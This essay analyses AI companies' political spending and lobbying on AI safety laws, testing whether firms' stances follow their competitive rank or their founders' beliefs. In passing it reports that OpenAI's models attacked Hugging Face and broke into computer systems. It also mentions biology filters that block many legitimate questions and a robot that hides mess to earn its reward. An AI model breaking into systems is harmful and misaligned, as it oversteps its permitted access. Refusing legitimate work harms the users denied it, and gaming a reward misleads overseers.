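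Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, spent $15 million for him, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Bores lost even though his side had nearly twice as much AI money as his opponents. His defeat is weak evidence that the industry can remove a legislator who regulates it, though other legislators may have taken it as a warning.

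### Meta's committees and Anthropic's gifts

Meta concentrated on the states, where most of the binding rules have passed. It gave $45 million to its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a committee for California (Freeman, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, 2026). It later added one committee for Republicans and another for Democrats, and began spending in Texas and Illinois (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). Meta's public reason was a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" (Quartz, *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level*, 2025).

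The committees refunded $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments". The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra for governor. After he won, Becerra promised to move quickly on safety standards and shutdown authority, so Meta may not get what it hoped for.

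Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic said its gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Money for public education can still free other donors' money for candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million directly to the linked super PAC, and several of his staff gave $2.15 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

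The $40 million gift is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, but only 0.06 percent of a year's revenue at the August rate. A very small gain in market share would repay it. The gift could make sense for a company worried about catastrophe or for one trying to burden its rivals.

The political risk may have been a greater burden on Anthropic than the money it gave. The administration had already forced it to suspend models and banned it from the Pentagon, and the *Wall Street Journal* warned that the second gift could renew the feud. A company interested only in profit might have avoided provoking officials with that much power over its products, unless it expected them to lose influence after the elections.

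### Results in November 2026

Bloomberg counted the congressional results soon after the elections, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| Network | Position | Spending on the midterms | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules in place of state ones | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | Over $63 million, by its own figures | 10 of 17 |

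Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. *The Intercept* found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general elections, HR NEWS reports. In the committee's biggest late effort, it and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

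Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most ambitious state AI laws. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but then went against his backers by coming out in favour of state AI rules.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, Infobae reports. He was wrong about the two main networks, since Public First spent more. But the opponents of stricter state rules would be well ahead if the $40 million that Meta's committees kept were included.

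Opponents of regulation also need fewer allies in Congress. A bill has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the elections. Opponents can therefore usually block a bill with 41 senators.

Anthropic, the leader, funded the campaign for stricter rules, while Meta and Andreessen Horowitz funded committees on the other side. Their positions on bills also fit the leader-laggard pattern. Brockman's donations did not fit the pattern and conflicted with some of OpenAI's own requests to Congress. He cancelled another $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Conway publicly distanced himself from the committee.

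### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in young companies and makes its money when a few of them become very large, first registered to lobby in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000 that quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later, its two founders had put $116 million into one set of elections, mostly for Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues.

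The firm calls these companies "Little Tech". It argues, as it did against SB 53, that rules on how models are built burden start-ups and entrench the leading firms. It would prefer laws that punish harmful uses of AI. Firms that don't yet exist can't lobby, so they do lack representation, and an investor that expects to own part of them has a reason to lobby for them.

However, the argument fits the laws badly. According to Popular Information, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed covered only companies with more than $100 million in revenue. The thresholds in the final law and for SB 53's heavier duties are higher. A rule that burdens only the leaders helps the firms behind them, so an investor that cared only about its start-ups' compliance costs should have welcomed these laws, or at least ignored them.

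Andreessen Horowitz's other investments offer a partial explanation. It owns a stake in OpenAI, according to *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. It has also invested in xAI, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, which would face the heavier duties under a spending test like the one Anthropic proposes. Because the firm has money in companies these laws cover as well as in those they exempt, it is a weaker stand-in for start-ups in the scores on bills.

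Andreessen Horowitz's stake in OpenAI can't fully explain its criticism of SB 53, because the firm kept criticising the bill after OpenAI had praised it. The firm may expect legislatures to lower the thresholds later, or it may dislike regulation on principle. Its case is strongest against proposals that exempt no company, such as Representative Jayapal's proposed charters for every AI company.

### Studies of industry influence

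Studies of industry influence give mixed support to the rival-cost explanation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy specialists, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees received a list of channels of influence and said which ones mattered. They named agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. They named donations and gifts in only four, though the super PACs didn't exist yet.

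Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI companies had not yet found a successful business to protect, which is no longer true. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, an argument that is even stronger now. A former congressional staffer described something close to the rival-cost explanation, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that competitors have to match it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 for formalising its existing practices would fit this.

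Seventeen interviews can suggest possible explanations but can't show how common each one is. The interviews also record what outsiders believed about companies before any US law on frontier AI had passed.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had drawn from earlier literature and media reports. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives that portray regulation as unnecessary, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

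The count measures how often the press reported such conduct, not how often the conduct changed a rule. The method also can't separate sincere objections from tactical ones, because a company that believes a rule will stifle innovation will use the same words as one that only claims to. Still, the most common narrative is an argument for less regulation, which is consistent with what most of the interviewees feared.

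In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected the public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

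In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

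Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. A leading developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an official may give this account more weight than ten cited articles. The study also doesn't record which policy each comment supported, so it can't show whether leaders and followers asked for different things.

### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tactic

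Accusing others of regulatory capture can itself be a form of lobbying. A firm that wants no regulation gains if the public sees every request for regulation as a trick, and the accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

The accusers also have influence. Issue One reports that Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang hold advisory posts under the Trump administration. Regulatory capture can also mean weakening rules, so their access deserves as much suspicion as Anthropic's donations.

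Sacks and Andreessen could still be right about Anthropic's motives, even if they benefit from the accusation. Wei and colleagues use a stricter standard for capture, which requires both industry influence and a resulting policy that harms the public interest. The moratorium on state laws doesn't meet that standard, despite the lobbying for it, because the Senate removed it. SB 53 might, depending on how much the outside audits it left out would have protected the public.

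## Firms whose position and rank moved separately

The rival-cost explanation predicts that a company's stance on binding rules will change when its rank does. For OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic, stance and rank mostly haven't changed together.

The lead changes too often to be a useful measure of rank. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that models typically held it for about seven weeks. Almost any change in a firm's stance since then came soon after one change of lead and soon before another.

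The gap between companies is a better guide than rank. In the tables, the gap is a company's best score on the index minus the best score any other company had at the time, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each model. A plus sign means a lead. Gaps of a point or two mean little, because Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model often spans eight points or more.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

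| Date | OpenAI's stance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Asks Congress for licences | +6.5 over Claude 2, released that July |
| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 | −0.9 |
| May 2025 | Asks the Senate for rules that do not slow it down | +2.2 |
| August 2025 | Asks California to defer to federal and European commitments | +2.9 |
| May 2026 | Supports compulsory audits in Illinois | +5.0 |
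| September 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules | +2 |

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He also wanted developers to test models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and brought in outside experts, so it already did much of what he proposed to make compulsory. Two critics writing for Econlib, a free-market economics site, called the proposed licences and tests barriers to entry.

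Their reading fits 2023 better than any later year. According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models, the only kind then on sale, improved by about 6 points a year, so OpenAI's lead amounted to roughly a year. Licences help a company most when it has a long lead, because they can keep out rivals that have not yet caught up. By August 2024 Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI, Meta was level and Google was about two points behind. Licences would no longer have kept these rivals out, so rank explains well why OpenAI changed its position and opposed SB 1047.

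OpenAI said it opposed the California bill because Congress should make the rules. Senator Wiener replied that he would prefer that too, but that Congress had not acted and probably wouldn't, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. But when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" rather than the federal licences OpenAI had earlier supported. Goldman (2025), who reported the testimony in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 and now hardly raised it.

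Altman also told the senators that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". A company that sees Chinese developers as its main rivals has a reason to resist American rules that don't bind them. But Chinese developers were still only months behind in September 2026, when OpenAI asked for mandatory rules.

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned California against a patchwork of state rules and compared it to red tape that could have lost the Space Race. OpenAI argued that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Here a leader used the rival-cost argument as a reason for lighter regulation.

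### OpenAI's turn toward binding rules

Several causes other than rank could explain OpenAI's change in 2026, and their timing helps to distinguish them. State laws spread before the security incidents. Bordelon (2026), in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reported on 20 May that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing. OpenAI's Lehane had turned to persuading large states to pass safety laws the industry could accept. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI's support for compulsory audits in Illinois had pleasantly surprised him.

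In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward a common baseline. OpenAI disclosed only afterwards that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused the company's first move toward binding state rules.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, something its own models had done. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

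This request fits the rival-cost explanation, though not because of OpenAI's rank. The company said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having already paid for them, it would lose little from a law that made its competitors pay too. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements could become a moat against smaller developers but might also be necessary. However, unless California lowered SB 53's revenue threshold, most of the cost would fall on large rivals such as Google and Meta.

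The political climate had also changed by September. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a safety bill while OpenAI lobbied Congress publicly and privately. OpenAI's stance matched the political climate in 2023, when senators wanted to hear about safety, and in 2025, when they wanted to hear about China. The match was poor in August 2024, because President Biden had already ordered developers to report their safety tests and California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047. In September 2026 Trump opposed a slowdown, so OpenAI's new position carried some political risk.

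Plans to sell shares may also have influenced OpenAI's position. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market. OpenAI had investors to reassure after the summer's incidents, but that motive can't explain its support for state audits in May, which came earlier.

OpenAI's demands in September were still milder than those of 2023. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405 on independent assessors and auditors, but he did not call for licences again. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted Congress to require evaluation gates before deployment. In his post, Lehane described such a gate only as OpenAI's own practice for its Astra model. He also listed SB 53 among the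 laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it.

Altman also avoided stricter proposals. In June he pitched mandatory evaluations with no approval required before release, if LeoDex's *Sam Altman pitches post-development AI regulation to Capitol Hill* is accurate. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies should begin safety work without waiting for a law, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He then told *Politico* that the world should accept some bad outcomes for AI's benefits, but not catastrophic risks or a loss of control. He called OpenAI's stance on regulation lighter than Anthropic's, according to the Hungarian summary in 444.hu's *„A világnak el kell fogadnia”, hogy az AI előnyei érdekében* (2026).

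OpenAI's rank therefore explains its change in position between 2023 and 2024 but not the change in 2026, when it was as close to the top as a year earlier. Altman's stated view of the danger matched his stance more closely than rank did. Business Standard notes that he signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, argued by mid-2025 that advances would be gradual and manageable, and said after the Hugging Face attack that it might be time to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose estimate of the hazard fell and then rose would change position in this way.

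### Meta's steady opposition

| Date | Meta's best model | Gap in points | Meta's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, open | −1.0 | Objects to SB 1047 |
| August 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, open | −17.0 | Lobbies against SB 53, after refusing the EU Code |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, closed | −3.3 | Is funding state campaigns against a patchwork of rules |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark line, closed | At least 8 behind on the Artificial Analysis index in October | Opposes a uniform pace, accepts outside evaluation |

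Within twelve months, Meta went from nearly tied with the leaders to more than a year behind them. It then recovered to within about three months of them. Its opposition to binding rules did not change either time. If its stance had depended on its rank, Meta should have been friendlier to SB 1047 in 2024, when its model was almost as good as any on the index, than to SB 53 in 2025.

Openness explains the first two rows better, since Meta's main objection to SB 1047 was about open-source development. Muse Spark then provided a natural test, because Meta could withdraw a closed flagship and so could much more easily obey rules that require control over a released model. Business Standard reports that Zuckerberg nevertheless warned that rules slowing American releases would give China the lead. He continued to resist common rules in September.

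The test is imperfect because Meta didn't give up open models. It released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August, according to Hindustan Times, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers to such models. iNews24 links his September position to this open strategy and to a worry that rules applied in advance would favour rich developers of closed models. Zuckerberg argued that competition and legal liability already gave companies enough reason to build safe AI. But he accepted evaluation by independent bodies, which is the closest Meta has come to softening its position. He did so after Meta's flagship model became closed, which could support the view that openness drives the company's stance.

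The remaining possible explanation is Zuckerberg himself. He ran Meta throughout and has argued that the real danger is a few companies controlling AI. His continued leadership could explain why Meta's stance didn't change, but so could its advertising revenue and its usual place behind the leaders. Meta's public position on binding rules stayed much the same after Alexandr Wang took charge of its AI work in 2025, although he had co-written a paper that described superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb. Without a change of chief executive, nobody can separate Zuckerberg's views from the company's interests.

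### Musk before and after xAI

| Date | Musk's position in the industry | His stance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | On the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit | Urges American governors to regulate AI before a disaster |
| August 2024 | xAI behind on most benchmarks | Supports SB 1047 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 level with OpenAI's o3, at 147.1 | xAI signs the safety chapter of the EU Code |
| September 2026 | xAI behind again | Backs slower development, distrusts a joint oversight body |

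Musk asked for regulation when he had no AI company to protect, and he kept asking when his own company trailed. If rank drove his stance, he should have turned against rules when he founded xAI and supported them again when it caught up. Grok 3 was 3.7 points behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, and xAI caught up that July, when Grok 4 matched o3. By late April 2026, xAI's best model on the index was 7 points behind OpenAI's.

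Business Standard lists Musk among the people who shifted, because he founded xAI, spent heavily to elect Trump and joined an administration committed to deregulation. His spending did help bring to power a government that fights state AI laws, and that should be weighed against his words. But he did not reverse what he asked of lawmakers on AI safety, and xAI signed the European safety chapter after he had left the administration.

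Musk's distrust of a joint oversight body is easier to explain by rivalry. According to iNews24, he agrees with slowing down but is wary of the largest companies writing the industry's rules together. OpenAI, which he is suing, would be one of them. Yandle would expect commercial interest to show in details such as who writes the rules. One would expect the owner of a trailing laboratory to share Musk's view on that question, but not his support for rules in general.

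### Anthropic before it led

| Date | Anthropic's best model | Gap in points | Anthropic's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | −6.5 | Asks the Senate for compulsory safety tests before release |
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.9 | Cautiously supports SB 1047 after asking for weaker enforcement |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | −5.7 | Endorses SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | −0.3 | Asks for mandatory outside evaluation and some power to block models |

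In July 2023 Anthropic was two years old, had little revenue and was about a year behind OpenAI, but Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that models should have to pass safety tests before release. If rank determined a firm's position, Anthropic should have been among the strongest opponents of new duties. A year later it had the top model on the index and asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047's advance enforcement. The two cases differ, since the 2023 testimony was to the federal government and the 2024 request concerned a state bill. Still, a company whose support depended on its lead would have supported advance checks more strongly as it rose.

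Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when it ranked behind OpenAI, xAI and Google on the index. On the index alone, it was a follower supporting a binding rule, which would count against the leader-laggard pattern. But programmers rated Claude highly, so the index may understate how strong a competitor Anthropic was that month. SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, which may explain why Anthropic received it more warmly, even if the company itself had not changed.

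One defence of the rival-cost explanation is that Anthropic expected to lead one day and wanted the rules in place early. Another is that safety rules always cost it less than they cost other firms, because its founders were researchers who had left OpenAI over disagreements about the direction of AI and its safety, so it had the staff and procedures from the start. Either argument could be right, but neither predicts a company's stance from its rank at the time. Under the first, a company at any rank could support any rule if it was optimistic enough about its future rank.

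### Which came first

The four histories contain four changes of stance clear enough to compare with rank.

| Change of stance | Gap before | Gap after | Change that rank predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: from licences to opposing SB 1047 | +6.5 | −0.9 | Less support, as happened |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024: from compulsory tests before release to weaker enforcement | −6.5 | +0.9 | More support |
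| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025: from cautious to full support for a state bill | +0.9 | −5.7 | Less support |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026: from lighter rules to mandatory ones | +2.9 | +2 | Little change |

Three of the changes came after the gap had moved by more than six points, and of those three only OpenAI's turn against SB 1047 went in the predicted direction. Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53 five months before the shift that would justify it, when Claude Opus 4.6 brought the company level with OpenAI in February 2026. Companies know about their own unreleased models, so their stances can change slightly before public scores do, but Anthropic would also have had to guess that its rivals' next models wouldn't pull ahead. There was no lasting shift in rank before or after OpenAI's turn toward mandatory rules.

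One success in three is about what chance would produce, since three changes that each had an even chance of going the predicted way would yield one success or none half the time. The four changes can therefore refute the claim that rank always drives stance, but they can't show that rank has no influence. The cases also aren't independent, because the same elections and the same attack on Hugging Face affected all four companies. They include Altman and Musk because their changes were conspicuous, and such changes may not be typical.

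Periods when a firm's rank changed but its stance didn't are also evidence, and Meta had the largest such change in rank. Between August 2024 and August 2025 it fell 16 points relative to the leaders, while its chief executive, open-weights policy and main business stayed the same. It opposed California's safety bill in both years.

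## Belief, mission and ideology as explanations

Meta opposed safety rules both when its models were near the top and when they were far behind, perhaps because Zuckerberg believes what he says about the rules. On this account, firms take the side their founders, staff and investors believe in. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe ask for binding rules, and people who think delay is the greater danger resist them.

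Belief and self-interest can lead a firm to make the same statements, so only cases where they predict different things can tell them apart. If belief drives a firm's stance, its people should have held the belief before they had a financial stake in it, and should sometimes act on it against their own interests. Open disagreement among a firm's employees also suggests belief, because they share its commercial interest. So does agreement between people whose firms have opposite interests.

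### What the founders wrote first

In June 2016, five years before they co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four other researchers. The paper described how a machine-learning system could do harm by accident. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up. In 2018 Amodei and Jack Clark, another future Anthropic founder, co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI with some two dozen colleagues. It suggested assessing the risks of sensitive research before publishing it.

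These writings make it very unlikely that Anthropic's founders invented the danger to sell Claude. They are much weaker evidence of the founders' views on binding rules, which the 2016 paper did not discuss.

Altman's early record is more explicit about regulation, and it fits poorly with the belief account. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and that governments should regulate its development. Nine years later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Altman may have become less worried by then, but his early belief did not determine the company's position once it had a business to defend.

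In 2014, before he had his own laboratory, Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He was setting up xAI by then, and a pause would have given it time to catch up, so the 2014 warning is better evidence of what he believes.

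On the other side, Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, according to Business Standard. Four months earlier, he had used Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to argue that some AI executives wanted rules in order to form a cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had already invested in AI companies, so neither text predates its financial interest. But in the manifesto he also listed sustainability and tech ethics as enemies, which an investor worried only about the cost of audits had no need to attack. A general dislike of restraint helps explain why the firm campaigned against state laws that exempted most of its start-ups.

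Belief also influenced who funded the laboratories. Anthropic's first investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both also gave money to research on AI risk, so some of the people most worried about AI had a financial stake in its commercial success.

### Employees against their employers

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of competing laboratories published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to pace automated AI research. A copy of the signatory list made that day had 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324.

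The table combines that copy with Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff that signed, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – |
| Others | 18 | – |

Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed are rough. He took the staff numbers from LinkedIn and counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. For Google, he seems to have divided signatories from the whole company by DeepMind's staff alone, which would make the share too high.

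Even so, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for the method to explain. Both companies led the field, sold access to models, were preparing to list their shares and endorsed the letter, yet Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Commercial interest doesn't explain that difference, but belief would if people worried about AI prefer to work at Anthropic. Signing may also have felt safer at Anthropic because Amodei and several co-founders had signed.

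The signatures from Meta count against the leader-laggard pattern. Meta's signatories include its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a vice president of AI research, Dawn Song. In September, Zuckerberg declined to support a coordinated slowdown. Ilya Sutskever also signed, although his company, Safe Superintelligence, is an entrant that has not yet caught up with the leaders. Thezvi noted that xAI was the one conspicuous absence, even though Musk has warned about AI for longer than most heads of AI labs.

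The signatories committed to very little, however. Song called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary, so her position and Zuckerberg's are compatible. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 safety paper and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

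Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter is therefore good evidence that worry is common across competing firms, but weak evidence of support for any particular law. It also doesn't rule out self-interest, since leaders and followers in Fudenberg and Koh's model both profit from a common limit when the danger is high, and the staff of AI companies often hold shares.

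A letter about an actual bill is a harder test of belief as an explanation. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Those three companies' interests cannot have dictated their employees' support for the bill. But the signatories were a small fraction of the companies' workforces, and the former employees risked less than the current ones.

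### Resignations and lost business

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, signed the July letter and resigned on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful. Josh Engels, another signatory, had left Google DeepMind in August. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February. In a letter quoted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, he wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

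Researchers who leave a leading laboratory shortly before it sells shares probably give up a lot of money, so the resignations are strong evidence of what these researchers believe. They are also evidence against belief as an explanation of Anthropic's conduct, since Sharma and Coxon both described a company in which competition was winning. If the people most troubled by the race leave, those who remain will also be more willing to accept it.

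Some employees who stay are just as worried. Minutes after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent over the next decade, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. His post does not read like an attempt to calm investors before a share sale.

Anthropic's own clearest loss came from its dealings with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the government demanded that Anthropic lift some of its restrictions on military use of Claude. The company refused to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the administration banned it. The two sides were still in court in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The previous July, the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic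 a contract worth up to $200 million. That is about 2 percent of a year's revenue at the end-of-2025 rate given in Tech Trenches' blog post *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*.

Anthropic's refusal placed no burden on its competitors, and it left a large customer free to switch to one of them. But the same post reports that Claude then rose to first place in Apple's App Store, that people deleted ChatGPT in large numbers, and that American forces kept using Claude through Palantir's software in operations against Iran. Anthropic may have lost little overall, though its managers could hardly have counted on that. The dispute was also about one customer's use of a product, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's character than of its reasons for wanting laws.

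In a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed other choices that put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their laxer filters. It had its Mythos-class models in February but withheld them from general release until June, which in Amodei's view probably used up much of a lead of several months. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. thezvi accepted that these choices put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

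The delay of Mythos is the most informative evidence. A leader that cares only about money would not halve its own lead, as in the earlier example of a two-month review, unless it expected publicity or freedom from liability in return. The change to Anthropic's filters is harder to interpret. In September, with the share sale approaching, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), while OpenAI was warning customers that its own safeguards might stop legitimate work. Better filters can interrupt less often without letting more dangerous requests through, so the figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards.

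Customers may also punish a political stance. After Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned the company that its customers were watching its policy staff, according to From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?*. Nobody has published a count of customers who left, but Anthropic's later growth suggests that few did.

A company can also delay its own model out of caution and still oppose rules. The Straits Times reports that Meta held back its Muse agent model for about five months, a delay Zuckerberg cited in September when he argued against a joint slowdown.

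### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be its best claim to act on belief. From 2023 the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if its competitors carried on. It abandoned that promise in February 2026, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). It now says it will consider a delay if it is ahead in the race and judges that continuing would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

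Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that the change was no U-turn. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Even the cautious leader in the earlier timing example refused to go first, but Anthropic had promised to do so anyway, and that promise set it apart from a company that was only protecting its position. Under the new policy, Anthropic's caution depends on its rank, and a leader that cared only about money could have written the same policy.

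Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the pledge with the company's valuation, which was $4 billion when Anthropic made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion when it dropped the promise. This suggests that Anthropic kept the promise while doing so cost little. The dates fit another explanation equally well. Anthropic may have hoped in 2023 that rivals or governments would adopt similar limits, and given up when they did not. Anthropic withdrew its most expensive promise in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms, so no simple account of its motives explains both decisions.

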